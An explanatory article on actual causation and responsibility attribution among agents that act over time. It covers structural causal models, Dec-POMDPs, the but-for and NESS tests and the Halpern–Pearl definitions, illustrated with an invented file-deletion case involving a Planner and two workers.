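# Actual causation and responsibility among agents that act over time and in groups

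## The question and the models used to answer it

Actual causation is the relation between a particular event and a particular outcome that it brought about. Philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists study it, and it becomes harder to determine when several agents act one after another and each reacts to what the others have done. An agent is anything that chooses actions, such as a person, a robot or a program that runs on a language model. When a group of agents produces a bad outcome, people want to know which action caused it and how much responsibility each agent bears. Since the early 2000s, researchers have proposed mathematical definitions of actual causation and responsibility, most of them based on the structural causal model.

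*Forward-Looking and Backward-Looking Responsibility Attribution in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, 2023) uses traffic lights as an example. Each agent controls the lights at one junction and sees only the traffic nearby. If a driver waits far too long at one junction, the agent there may have timed its lights badly, or earlier choices by agents at other junctions may have left it unable to prevent the queue.

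Such a failure raises three questions that are easy to confuse: what caused the outcome, how responsible each agent is, and who must answer for it. Triantafyllou describes the standard approach as first identifying the decisions that were pivotal for the outcome, then giving each agent a degree of responsibility based on them. Who must answer for the outcome is a separate question because it depends on duties as well as causes.

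*Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) addresses that last question with a proposed system for auditing machines controlled by language models. The people asking the question include an operator who needs to know what to repair, an insurer, a regulator and the vendor of a suspect part. The system follows the law of negligence and reports four findings separately: which duties were in force, who breached one, whether the breach made a difference, and how large the loss was. A party can therefore breach a duty without affecting the outcome, and an innocent party can be causally involved in the harm. For example, suppose a malicious insider adopts the rule "if my colleague's message is there, send the harmful command and cite that message; otherwise behave". The harm would not have happened without the colleague's innocent message, so the colleague is causally involved. Du and Chen would not call the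 colleague culpable, because they reserve that word for someone whose own conduct breached a duty.

The responsible party may not have acted in the run. In an example from *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026), an agent fails at a web task, and the developer who deployed it without adequate checks bears part of the responsibility. Without prior authorisation or a warning about the risk, the user bears almost none, and the institution bears the rest. Identifying the parties can also be difficult. *Auditable Agents* (2026) describes an agent A that hands a task to an agent B, which uses a third party's add-on to call an outside service and gets back sensitive data. The log records B's call but not A's part in starting it.

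Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, contrasts the general claim that smoking causes lung cancer with the particular claim that David's thirty years of heavy smoking caused his cancer last year. The general claim is about what tends to happen, which philosophers call type causation. The particular claim is about actual causation, also called token or singular causation. The general claim can be true while the particular one is false, if something else gave David cancer.

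The other distinction is between judging a policy, meaning an agent's rule for choosing actions, and judging one run. Triantafyllou calls the first forward-looking responsibility, which concerns what the policies can be expected to bring about over all the ways things might go, and the second backward-looking responsibility, which concerns what the agents did on one occasion. An example in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) illustrates the difference. Two cars approach an icy junction and will crash unless at least one of them stops. If it brakes, the first car has a 0.2 chance of failing to stop, and the second has a 0.6 chance. Neither car ever brakes, so a crash is certain. Mu and Najib assign the first car a responsibility of 0.64 and the second 0.24, because the first was more likely to stop if it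 braked. The two figures add up to 0.88, which is how much the risk of a crash would fall, from 1 to 0.12, if both cars braked.

Suppose a crash happened on a morning when the ice at the first car's approach was so bad that the car would have slid through the junction even if it had braked. Its braking alone would have made no difference, but its score is still 0.64. Mu and Najib describe their measure as retrospective, but it scores a set of policies by their odds. Judging this particular crash requires a way to hold the state of the ice fixed while changing what a driver did.

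### Structural causal models

A counterfactual is a statement about what would have happened had something been different. Structural causal models give such statements an exact meaning, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation*, they are now the most popular way to connect causation with counterfactuals. Halpern's version divides a situation's variables into exogenous and endogenous variables. Factors outside the model determine the values of the exogenous variables. Each endogenous variable has an equation that determines its value from the values of other variables. A context assigns a value to every exogenous variable.

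Halpern illustrates this with a forest fire. There are three endogenous variables, each equal to 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not: $L$ for lightning, $MD$ for a match that an arsonist drops, and $FF$ for the fire. An exogenous variable determines whether lightning strikes and whether the arsonist drops the match, and in the context of interest both happen. The equation for the fire depends on how dry the forest is, so to speak. If it takes both the lightning and the match to burn it down, then

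$$FF = \min(L, MD),$$

and if either is enough,

$$FF = \max(L, MD).$$

In both versions $L = 1$, $MD = 1$ and $FF = 1$, but the versions differ in what would have happened otherwise. To find out what would have happened without the match, we perform an intervention by replacing the equation for $MD$ with $MD = 0$ and leaving the other equations unchanged. We then solve the equations again in the same context. Lightning still strikes, and the forest survives under the first equation but burns under the second. So even an investigator with a perfect record of what happened would need the equations to determine what the match contributed.

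The equals sign in these equations works in one direction only, from causes to effects. If rangers put out the fire, the right intervention sets $FF = 0$ and leaves the lightning and the match unchanged, so we can't infer that there was no lightning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) gives the example of a gas grill whose flame normally depends on the gas level and the igniter. Pouring kerosene into the grill and lighting it with a match sets the flame independently of both. Definitions of actual cause usually assume that the equations contain no loops, so the variables can be ordered and each computed from those before it. The equations then have exactly one solution in each context.

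In such a model, "did nothing" is a value like any other. Philosophers disagree about whether an absence can be a cause. If Anna fails to water her plant and it dies, some hold that her failure killed it, while David Armstrong held that omissions are not part of what drives events. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2022) lays out several positions. A modeller can write "Anna waters the plant = 0" without settling the dispute, which is useful when agents may refuse, wait or fail to step in.

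Someone still has to choose the variables. The forest-fire model, for example, leaves out oxygen and assumes there is enough of it. Halpern and Pearl, in *Causes and Explanations*, accept that two closely related models can give different answers about whether one event caused another. They count this as an advantage because the argument is then about which model better represents the situation, much as arguments in court often are. A model contains what happened and what would have happened under each intervention, but a definition of actual cause is still needed to pick out which events were causes. The obvious definition is that an event is a cause if the outcome would not have occurred without it, but this fails when a second event would have produced the same outcome in the first one's absence.

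### Agents that act over time

The forest fire has no agent who watches and responds. For that, researchers use a family of models from planning and machine learning. A state is a full description of the situation at one step. In a multi-agent Markov decision process, every agent sees the state, each picks an action, and the combination of their actions, together with chance, produces the next state. Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2023), in *Agent-Specific Effects*, define it by six ingredients:

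- a set of states;
- the agents $1, \ldots, n$;
- a set of available actions for each agent;
- transition probabilities $T(s' \mid s, \mathbf{a})$, the chance of moving to state $s'$ when the agents take the joint action $\mathbf{a}$ in state $s$;
- a horizon, the number of steps;
- a probability distribution over starting states.

"Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state and the present actions. Agent $i$'s policy $\pi_i(a_i \mid s)$ gives the probability that it takes action $a_i$ in state $s$. A trajectory is the sequence of states and joint actions in one run of the process, up to the final state. The running example is a hospital patient with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. An AI system proposes a treatment, a clinician accepts or overrides it, the patient's condition changes, and the cycle repeats.

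Agents often see much less than the whole state. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013) mentions two robots that push a box together, each relying on its own sensors because communication would take time away from pushing. The paper's model, the decentralized partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP), adds a set of possible observations for each agent and a table with the probability of each combination of observations. Each agent's policy now maps the history of its own observations to an action. The agents share one reward, and the planner looks for the set of policies with the highest expected total reward.

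Finding the best policies is much harder when agents have partial rather than full sight. Bernstein and colleagues proved that, with partial sight, the problem is complete for nondeterministic exponential time even for two agents, so no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time. Analyzing a finished run does not require this search, because it uses the policies the agents actually followed.

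The model has to specify what information each agent acted on. A complete history grows with every step, and an agent may not keep all of it. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022), in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, therefore give each agent an information state, which holds everything its choice depends on at that step. A rule updates the information state after each action and observation, and the agent's policy uses only that state to assign probabilities to actions. If an agent remembers only the last message it received, two different conversations that end in the same message leave it in the same information state, so its action probabilities are the same after either one.

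### Turning a decision process into a causal model

A decision process gives the odds of each next step, but those odds don't determine what would have happened in one particular run. *Woulda, Coulda, Shoulda* (Buesing, Weber and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with Alice, who had two job offers and joined the first company. A month later, she wonders how the second job would have turned out. The general odds of liking a job there are a poor answer, because each company had definite working conditions that month, which Alice couldn't see and which didn't depend on her choice. She wants to know what the second company would have been like for her under those conditions.

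Buesing and colleagues get from odds to an answer by moving all the chance outside the model. Suppose a worker obeys an order with probability 0.7. Before the run starts, draw a number $U$ evenly from between 0 and 1, and let the worker obey whenever $U$ is below 0.7. The worker still obeys 70% of the time, but once $U$ has a value nothing random remains in the choice. Buesing and colleagues proved that one can always rewrite a process with a single, partially sighted agent in this way. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic extend the result to Dec-POMDPs, which then consist of four kinds of equation:

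- the state follows from the previous state and the agents' previous actions, $S_t = g^S(S_{t-1}, A_{t-1}, U^S_t)$;
- the observations follow from the state, $O_t = g^O(S_t, U^O_t)$;
- agent $i$'s information state follows from what it now sees, its previous information state and what it last did, $I_{i,t} = g^I_i(O_{i,t}, I_{i,t-1}, A_{i,t-1}, U^I_{i,t})$;
- agent $i$'s action follows from its information state, $A_{i,t} = g^A_i(I_{i,t}, U^A_{i,t})$.

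Each $U$ represents the randomness that enters at that point, and the values of all the $U$s together are the context. When the process is fully observed, the model omits observations and information states, and each action depends directly on the state and its own noise. Each equation uses only earlier variables, so there are no loops, and each context yields exactly one trajectory.

We can now answer "What if agent $i$ had acted otherwise at step $t$?" by replacing the equation for $A_{i,t}$ with the alternative action, keeping every other equation and the context unchanged, and running the model forward. The new trajectory matches the old one up to step $t$. After that, anything may change, including the other agents' actions, because their equations still determine how they respond to what they see. To ask about a different policy, we replace the equations for all of that agent's actions.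 In Mu and Najib's example, the state of the ice would be part of the context, so we could ask about braking on that particular morning.

Engineers can sometimes carry out this procedure literally. Du and Chen's system re-runs an incident with the same model weights, the same random seeds and one altered message. For the replays to match exactly, Du and Chen have to run them one at a time on an otherwise idle server, because processing several requests together changes the order in which the computer adds numbers, which changes the rounding. For a commercial model on someone else's servers, they use repeated runs and statistics instead. More often, investigators know the trajectory but not the context behind it. Several causal models can fit the same probabilities but give different counterfactual answers, so the result is an estimate that depends on further assumptions.

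### The deletion case

A small invented case will allow a comparison of the definitions on the same facts. It has three agents: a Planner and two workers. (The cast resembles one of the test environments in Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, where a language model instructs two actors in a grid world.)

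At step 1 the Planner sends both workers a faulty order to delete files that should be kept. At step 2 Worker 1 deletes them. At step 3 Worker 2 looks for the files, finds them gone and does nothing, but it would have deleted them if they had still been there. Neither worker deletes anything without an order. Losing the files counts as a loss of 1, whoever deletes them. There is no penalty for a worker that ignores the order or for a Planner that never sends it.

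| Variable | Meaning | Equation | Value in the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| $P$ | the Planner sends the order | $P = u$ | 1 |
| $D_1$ | Worker 1 deletes the files | $D_1 = P$ | 1 |
| $F$ | the files are still there at step 3 | $F = 1 - D_1$ | 0 |
| $D_2$ | Worker 2 deletes the files | $D_2 = P \times F$ | 0 |
| $Y$ | the loss | $Y = \max(D_1, D_2)$ | 1 |

The context is $u = 1$, which stands for whatever led the Planner to send the order. The files exist at the start, and everything after the order is deterministic. Worker 1's information state is whether it has an order. Worker 2's information state is whether it has an order and whether the files exist, so it sees the result of Worker 1's action but not the action itself.

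Suppose Worker 1 had refused. We replace the equation $D_1 = P$ with $D_1 = 0$ and keep $u$ at 1. The order still goes out, so $P = 1$, and the files are there at step 3, so $F = 1$. Worker 2 is now in a different information state from the actual run, and its unchanged equation gives $D_2 = 1 \times 1 = 1$. The loss is again 1, this time through Worker 2's action.

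## The but-for test and the cases that defeat it

The but-for test, or *sine qua non*, counts an action as a cause of an outcome if the outcome would not have occurred without it. Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, calls it perhaps the most widely used test of causation in injury cases and traces it to David Hume, who wrote in 1748 that "if the first object had not been, the second never had existed". In 1973 the philosopher David Lewis built a theory of causation on this idea. He took "if A had not happened, B would not have happened" to be true when B doesn't happen in the closest possible world to ours in which A doesn't happen. With structural equations, as Halpern (2018) points out in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, the closest world in which a variable has a new value is simply the one that an intervention on that variable produces.

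Formally, $X = x$ is a but-for cause of an outcome $\varphi$ in model $M$ and context $u$ if both occurred and there is some other value $x'$ such that

$$(M, u) \models [X \leftarrow x']\,\neg\varphi.$$

In words, setting $X$ to $x'$ would have prevented $\varphi$ in this model and context. If $X$ has many possible values, only one of them needs to prevent $\varphi$.

The test extends to sets of actions. A set is a but-for cause if changing all its actions together in some way would have prevented the outcome, and no smaller part of the set would have sufficed. Without this minimality condition, as Halpern notes, dropping a lit cigarette and sneezing would together count as a cause of a fire. If the forest needs both lightning and a match to burn, each is a but-for cause, but if either is enough, only the pair is a but-for cause.

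### Overdetermination

An outcome is overdetermined when two or more causes take effect and each is sufficient by itself. Wright and Puppe (2016), in *Causation*, give the example of two fires that merge and destroy a house. The house would still have burned if either fire had been absent, so neither is a but-for cause. Votes in an election can also fail the but-for test. If Mr. B beats Mr. G by 6 votes to 5, each of his six voters is a but-for cause of his win. If he wins 11–0, none of his voters is, because he would still have won 10–1 if any one of them had switched. Six voters would have to switch to defeat him, so the minimal sets of voters who could have changed the result are the 462 possible groups of six.

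Lewis set such cases aside because he thought people had no firm opinions about them. Wright and Puppe reply that almost everyone firmly regards each fire as a cause. They also reject testing the fires as a group. They argue that a group test lets in irrelevant conditions, since a real cause combined with anything else will pass, and that it fails to distinguish a fire that helped destroy the house from one that arrived too late. Requiring the group to be minimal excludes the irrelevant conditions but not the late fire. If the first fire has burned the house to ashes before the second arrives, the two still form a minimal set.

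Some defenders of the test describe the outcome in more detail instead. With only one fire, the house might have burned at a different minute or left different debris. But enough detail can make anything a cause. Wright and Puppe reply that if we describe an injury as "the injury of a man in a hat", the hat becomes necessary for it. In *Causation and the Law*, Fumerton and Kress (2001) make the same point with a pedestrian who walks past a shooting. The pedestrian's gravity pulls very slightly on the bullet, so the victim would not have died in exactly that way if the pedestrian had stayed at home.

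### Preemption and delay

In preemption, one cause brings about the outcome and a backup never takes effect. Beckers (2020), in *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation*, describes a trainee assassin who shoots a victim while a supervisor stands by, ready to shoot if the trainee loses nerve. The trainee's shot is not a but-for cause of the death, because the supervisor would otherwise have fired. But only the trainee's bullet hit the victim, so it seems absurd to deny that the shot was a cause.

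This is early preemption, since the backup drops out before the outcome occurs. Lewis could still count the trainee's pulling the trigger as a cause of the death, because he required only a chain of but-for steps between them. The bullet's flight depends on the trainee's pulling the trigger, and the death depends on the bullet's flight because the supervisor has already held fire by the time the bullet is in the air.

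The method fails in late preemption, where the outcome itself stops the backup. Suppose one fire burns a house down while another is still on its way. Until the house is gone, the other fire remains able to destroy it, so no step in the chain makes the destruction depend on the first fire. (Two children who throw rocks at the same bottle, one slightly ahead of the other, are a well-known example of the same problem.)

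Delayed effects make the but-for test harder to rely on, because other people have time to act before the effect arrives. Suppose Paula puts a slow poison in Victoria's tea and Victoria drinks it. If nobody does anything further, the poisoning is a but-for cause of her death. If a companion has an antidote and withholds it, the companion's inaction is a but-for cause too. But if Sharon shoots Victoria dead before the poison works, neither the poisoning nor the shot is a but-for cause. Paula does the same thing in each case, but whether it is a but-for cause depends on what somebody else does later.

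Adding the time of death to the outcome would make Sharon's shot a but-for cause. Friedrich Toepel, who defends the test, justifies including the time by arguing that killing is essentially shortening a life. Wright and Puppe object with the case of a traveller in the desert. One enemy poisons the traveller's water, a second enemy who knows nothing about the poison empties the canteen, and the traveller dies of thirst. The second enemy caused the death, but thirst may have killed the traveller more slowly than the poison would have.

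### Omissions and switches

The test usually finds too many causes when it is applied to omissions. In an example Halpern discusses, Billy is in a hospital with 100 doctors, and the one assigned to him forgets to give him his medicine. Billy is still sick the next day. He would have recovered if any of the 100 had treated him, so all 100 failures to treat him are but-for causes. Fumerton and Kress describe a switchman who fails to pull a switch, and two trains collide. The collision would also not have happened if Bill Gates had been carefully monitoring the switchman. They conclude that it was foolish to expect causation alone to narrow the list of causes much, since most of the narrowing comes from judgments about who is legally responsible.

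The but-for test can also fail when either of two omissions would have been enough for the harm. Suppose a mechanic fails to repair a car's brakes, the driver then fails to press them, and the car crashes. Repairing the brakes would not have prevented the crash, because the driver never pressed them, and pressing them would not have prevented it either, because they were broken. Neither omission is a but-for cause of the crash, although either person might have been expected to prevent it.

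A switch changes the route to an outcome without changing the outcome. In a case that Halpern takes from the philosopher Ned Hall, a railway engineer flips a switch and sends a train down the right-hand track instead of the left. The tracks rejoin further on, so the train arrives either way. Flipping the switch is not a but-for cause of the arrival, which seems correct. But a switch can have the same structure as preemption. If the model has one variable for "the train took the left track" and another for "the train took the right track", flipping the switch puts the train on one track and keeps it off the other, just as the trainee's decision to shoot leads to one shot and prevents the supervisor's. Anyone who revises the but-for test so that the trainee's shot counts as a cause therefore has to explain why the flip doesn't.

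### The test applied to the deletion case

If the Planner had not sent the order, neither worker would have deleted anything. We set $P = 0$ and get $D_1 = 0$, $D_2 = 0$ and $Y = 0$, so the order is a but-for cause of the loss. Worker 1's deletion is not a but-for cause, because Worker 2 would have deleted the files if Worker 1 had not.

This is a case of late preemption, which Lewis's chain of steps doesn't solve. Unlike the supervisor, who watches the trainee, Worker 2 watches the files and stays ready to act as long as they are safe.

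To count Worker 1 as part of a but-for cause, we have to test the two workers together. Setting both $D_1 = 0$ and $D_2 = 0$ gives $Y = 0$, and changing either variable alone does not. The pair "Worker 1 deletes, Worker 2 does nothing" is therefore a minimal set and a but-for cause. Worker 2 does nothing in both the actual run and the alternative. It is in the set only because we have to stop it from deleting the files when Worker 1 refuses. If we instead required every member of the set to act differently from how it actually did, Worker 2 would have to delete the files, so they would still be lost and Worker 1 would not belong to any but-for cause.

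### The NESS test

Hume also defined a cause as an object followed by another, where all objects similar to the first are followed by objects similar to the second. This definition concerns what is sufficient for an outcome rather than what is necessary for it. John Stuart Mill developed the idea into an account based on laws of nature, in which a set of conditions together produces an effect. H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré brought it into legal theory in 1959. They wrote that a condition may be necessary only in the sense that "it is required to complete this set". In 1985 Richard Wright named this the NESS test, for "necessary element of a sufficient set". Under this test, an event is a cause if it belongs to a set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the outcome but would not have been sufficient without the event.

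This works well for overdetermination. One fire, together with oxygen, dry fuel and a standing house, is sufficient for the house's destruction. Without that fire, the remaining conditions are not sufficient, because we don't have to include the other fire in the set. In the 11–0 election, we can group any voter with five others. Six votes are sufficient to win and five are not, so every voter is a cause.

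Cases with unequal contributions are harder. Halpern discusses an example of Wright's in which one defendant discharges 15 units of effluent, another discharges 13, and 14 are enough to cause injury. The larger discharge is a but-for cause. The smaller one seems unnecessary to any sufficient set, because the 15 units are already enough. Wright would describe the larger discharge in such cases as "at least one unit", so that the 13 units from the smaller discharge are needed to reach 14. Puppe rejects this approach. Halpern's answer depends on what the first defendant could have done. If the only options were 0 and 15 units, the smaller discharge was not a cause, but if that defendant could have released 4 units, it was.

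Preemption causes more trouble for the test. Fumerton and Kress consider a ship that cannot reach port because a bridge has collapsed into the channel. A second bridge, further upriver, has collapsed too. Wright denies that the second collapse caused the delay, since the ship never got that far. But the second bridge blocked the only route, and the ship was below it. Together with the laws of nature, these facts guarantee that the ship will not arrive. The second collapse is a necessary element of this sufficient set, so it passes the test.

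The natural reply is that "sufficient" has to mean causally sufficient. We can work out a flagpole's height from the length of its shadow and the angle of the sun, but the shadow doesn't make the pole that tall. Wright and Puppe therefore require that every condition in a causal law be fulfilled. One condition for poison to kill someone is that the person is still alive when it takes effect, and Victoria wasn't. Fumerton and Kress object that this comes close to defining causation in terms of itself.

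The circularity is less worrying in a structural model. The equations already specify what depends on what and in which direction, so the only remaining task is to work out which events were causes on a particular occasion. This is enough for an investigator who has a model of the system, though it won't satisfy someone who wants to explain causation without using causal notions.

Halpern used such models to define sufficiency. A set of events is *sufficient* for an outcome if setting the variables to those values produces the outcome in every context. It is *strongly sufficient* if this remains true when we also fix any other variables at their actual values. An event is a cause if it belongs to a strongly sufficient set of actual events that would not be strongly sufficient without it. To apply this to Victoria, we add a variable for whether she is alive until the poison acts and then dies.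 Its actual value is 0, because Sharon shot her first. If we fix it at 0, the poison no longer guarantees her death, so Paula's act isn't a cause.

The account also gives the right verdict in the deletion case. Worker 1's deletion guarantees the loss by itself, whatever else we fix at its actual value, and so does the Planner's order. Without them the loss is not guaranteed, because in some context the Planner never sends the order, so both are causes. Worker 2's inaction is not a cause, because it adds nothing to any set that is sufficient for the loss.

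Halpern found a weakness in this version. Suppose officials would have called off a vote in bad weather. No set of votes then guarantees a winner in every context, so nobody's vote is a cause of the result, even on a fine day. He therefore requires sufficiency only within a chosen range of contexts. Fumerton and Kress raise a similar difficulty about chance. Someone plants a bomb that explodes when a radioactive element with a half-life of a thousand years decays, and it explodes after five minutes. Nothing was sufficient for the explosion, but planting the bomb was a but-for cause of it.

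Beckers found a case where Halpern's version misses a but-for cause. If the trainee loses their nerve and the supervisor shoots, the supervisor's shot is a but-for cause of the death. But somebody shoots in every context of that model, so the death is guaranteed before we put any event in the set. The shot therefore cannot be a necessary element of the set.

Beckers instead treats each equation as a causal law and applies the NESS test to one equation at a time to identify direct causes. To count as a cause, an event must be linked to the outcome by a chain of these direct causes. He then adds the counterfactual condition that some alternative to the event would not have led to the same outcome along the same chain or part of it. Worker 1's deletion passes because it produces the loss directly, whereas a refusal would have produced it only through Worker 2. But the engineer's flip also passes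 if the railway model has a variable for each track.

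## The Halpern–Pearl definition and its rivals

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl keep the but-for test but let us hold other facts fixed while we apply it. If Worker 1 had refused and Worker 2 had still done nothing, the files would have survived, so Worker 1's deletion counts as a cause. It is hard to say which facts we may hold fixed, and at what values. Halpern and Pearl gave one answer in 2001 and another in 2005, and Halpern gave a third in 2015. *Causality Without Causal Models* (Halpern and Pass, 2025) calls the resulting definition the most influential one, judging by citations.

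All three versions have the same form. A set of events $X = x$ is an actual cause of an outcome $\varphi$, in a given model and context, if it meets three conditions:

- the events and the outcome both happened;
- the outcome depends on the events under an allowed contingency, which is a choice of other variables to hold at stated values during the test;
- no smaller part of the set meets the first two conditions.

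The versions differ only in which contingencies the second condition allows.

### Three versions of the second condition

The 2001 version lets us choose any set $W$ of other variables and give them any values $w$, including values they never had. Under that contingency, changing the suspected cause to some alternative $x'$ must prevent the outcome:

$$(M, u) \models [X \leftarrow x', W \leftarrow w]\,\neg\varphi.$$

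This alone would count too many things as causes, so Halpern and Pearl also required that the outcome still occur when $X$ has its actual value and $W$ is set to $w$, even if we also return any of the remaining variables to their actual values.

Hopkins and Pearl found a case that this check doesn't rule out. A prisoner dies if A loads B's gun and B shoots, or if C loads and shoots a gun alone. In fact, A loads B's gun, B doesn't shoot, and C does. In the contingency where B shoots and C doesn't, the prisoner's death depends on A, so the 2001 version counts A's loading as a cause. The 2005 version requires the outcome to occur even if we impose only part of the contingency. If we only stop C, B still doesn't shoot and the prisoner lives even though A loaded the gun, so the 2005 version doesn't count A's loading as a cause.

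In 2015 Halpern stopped allowing invented values. We may freeze other variables only at the values they actually had. The second condition now requires a set $W$, with actual values $w^*$, and an alternative $x'$ such that

$$(M, u) \models W = w^* \quad\text{and}\quad (M, u) \models [X \leftarrow x', W \leftarrow w^*]\,\neg\varphi.$$

The check in the other direction is unnecessary, because leaving $X$ and $W$ at their actual values reproduces what happened. The prisoner's case is also easier, because C did shoot, so the death does not depend on A whichever variables are frozen.

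Halpern calls the frozen variables, their values and the alternative $x'$ together a *witness*. If a cause consists of several events, each event is *part of a cause*. He proved that every but-for cause consisting of one event is a cause under all three versions. He also proved that every part of a cause under the 2015 version is a cause under the two older ones, which makes the 2015 version the strictest.

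Freezing variables separates one route to an outcome from the others. Halpern and Pass defend the method, which can look like a trick for getting the right answer, with the example of a loan decision. An applicant's gender affects both their salary and how reliable the lender thinks they are. Both affect the decision, but we may think that only salary should. To find the effect of gender through salary alone, we change gender and freeze the lender's opinion of the applicant's reliability.

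### Rocks and fires

In the best-known test case, two children, Suzy and Billy, both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle a moment later if Suzy's had missed.

Suppose we use only three variables: $ST$ for Suzy's throw, $BT$ for Billy's throw and $BS$ for the bottle shattering. Then

$$BS = \max(ST, BT).$$

Under the 2015 version, neither throw is a cause by itself. If we hold either child's throw at its actual value of 1, the bottle shatters whatever the other child does. Changing both throws saves the bottle, so the two throws together are a cause and each is part of it. The model doesn't distinguish Suzy's throw from Billy's because it has no variable for whose rock hit the bottle.

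Halpern and Pearl therefore add $SH$ for "Suzy's rock hits" and $BH$ for "Billy's rock hits the intact bottle":

$$SH = ST, \qquad BH = BT \times (1 - SH), \qquad BS = \max(SH, BH).$$

Billy's rock did not hit, so $BH = 0$. If we hold $BH$ at 0 and stop Suzy from throwing, the bottle survives, so Suzy's throw is a cause by itself. Billy's throw is not a cause by itself, because Suzy's rock hits whether or not he throws, and freezing other variables at their actual values doesn't change that. The two throws aren't a joint cause either, because Suzy's throw meets the second condition without Billy's.

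The three-variable model has the same equation as the forest fire in which either lightning or a match is enough. Here too, the 2015 version treats the lightning and the match as one joint cause. Under the older versions, each is a separate cause, because they let us suppose that the arsonist never dropped the match. If the fire needs both, each is a cause under every version. Halpern admits that some people will want to call the lightning a cause in both cases, but he sees an advantage in a definition that distinguishes them. He adds that what people ordinarily call a cause is often part of a cause in his sense.

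Extra variables can change this verdict too. Suppose we record how the fire started, with one variable each for "lightning only", "match only" and "both". The first two are 0. If we hold them at 0 and take away the lightning, "both" becomes 0 and there is no fire, so the lightning is now a cause by itself, as is the match. If we add only the variable for "match only", the lightning is still a cause but the match isn't part of one. Halpern defends this result by arguing that a modeller who adds only that variable cares only whether the fire was due to lightning.

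### The deletion case

To test Worker 1's deletion, we freeze Worker 2's inaction at $D_2 = 0$ and make Worker 1 refuse. Then

$$Y = \max(D_1, D_2) = \max(0, 0) = 0.$$

Worker 1's deletion is therefore a cause, and so is the Planner's order, which is a but-for cause. Under the but-for test, Worker 1's deletion was a cause only when paired with Worker 2's inaction. That inaction is now part of the contingency rather than part of the cause.

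But in this contingency, Worker 2 has an order to delete the files, finds them and leaves them alone, which its own equation rules out. A definition that uses information states treats such reactions separately.

### Bogus prevention and normality

An assassin who has a lethal poison has a change of heart and doesn't put it in the victim's coffee. A bodyguard, who doesn't know this, adds an antidote. The victim drinks the coffee and survives. Most people would deny that the antidote caused the survival, because there was no poison to neutralize.

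The 2001 and 2005 versions count the antidote as a cause, because it would have made a difference if the assassin had used the poison. The 2015 version doesn't let us add the poison to the contingency, so the antidote isn't a cause by itself. But "antidote and no poison" is a joint cause, and the bodyguard's act is part of it.

The problem affects more than one version of the definition. The victim survives if there is no poison or if there is an antidote, which is the forest fire equation with different labels. A definition that uses only the equations and the actual values must therefore treat the antidote the same way as the match. Halpern concluded in 2008 that causation must involve more than structural equations.

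He added the notion of normality. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Dale Miller had observed that when people imagine an event not happening, they tend to change something exceptional rather than something routine. Suppose a commuter always leaves work at 5:30 and gets home at 6:00, but one day unusually bad traffic delays him until 6:10. People blame the traffic, although leaving at 5:20 would also have helped. In a later version of the definition by Halpern and the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock, a witness counts only if the world it describes is at least as normal as the actual one. A world with poison and no antidote doesn't qualify, so the bodyguard's act is no longer even part of a cause.

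Hitchcock also described a harder variant, in which the assassin poisons the coffee only because the antidote is already in it, perhaps to make the bodyguard look good. All three versions of the Halpern–Pearl definition count the antidote as a cause of the survival, because if we hold the poisoning fixed and remove the antidote, the victim dies. Intuitively this is wrong, because the antidote only countered a threat it had itself created. Halpern replies that the witness is abnormal, since the assassin poisons the coffee in it without the antidote, the only thing that would have led to the poisoning.

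This reply could also remove causes that we want to keep. In the witness for Worker 1, Worker 2 ignores files that it would have deleted. In the witness for Suzy, Billy's accurate rock fails to hit. Both contradict the story in much the same way as the assassin's pointless poisoning. To keep Worker 1 as a cause, we need a ranking in which it is normal enough for Worker 2 to spare the files, perhaps because an agent ought not to delete files that people want to keep. But then the finding of cause depends partly on a judgment about how agents should behave, and two investigators who agree on every equation can disagree about who caused the loss.

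### Other objections

Liu and Belle (2025), in *A Counterfactual Cause in Situation Calculus*, say the most severe issue with the Halpern–Pearl account is that it depends on the choice of model. They suggest that if we add variables that record which throw hit the bottle, we seem to write the answer into the model and then read it back out. It is also unclear how many such variables to add when two long sequences of actions overlap.

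The objection is weaker when the variables come from a record of events. In the deletion case, $F$ and $D_2$ are what Worker 2 saw and did, and we would include them even if we had no opinion about Worker 1. The 2015 version also removed one source of arbitrary results. Suppose candidate A beats candidate B by 17 votes to 2. Under the older versions, B's two voters become causes of A's victory if we add a third candidate who gets no votes, because we can then imagine eight of A's voters switching to that candidate. Under the 2015 version, B's voters are never causes of A's win.

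Nobody has proved that any of these definitions is correct. Halpern writes that he knows of no convincing way to argue that a definition is correct, and that the best one can do is show that it is useful. In practice, the evidence consists of people's reactions to a collection of stories, and people react differently to some of them.

The definition also takes a lot of computation to apply. With $n$ variables besides the suspected cause and the outcome, there are $2^n$ sets we might freeze, which is 8 in the deletion case and more than a billion with 30 variables. Halpern proved that deciding whether a single event is a cause under the 2015 version is NP-complete. We can check a proposed witness quickly, but no known method finds one quickly in every case.

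For causes that may contain several events, we must also show that no smaller set would do. The problem is then complete for the class $D_1^P$, which combines finding a witness for one claim with proving that no witness exists for another. The older versions are harder, with the 2001 version complete for $\Sigma_2^P$ and the 2005 version for $D_2^P$, because each contingency we try requires a further search through the settings that might defeat it.

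### Sufficiency and simplified models

Several rivals are based on what is sufficient for an outcome, as the NESS test is. In *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021), Beckers proposed one that depends on whether some actual events guarantee the outcome through a chosen network of variables, whatever values the variables outside that network take.

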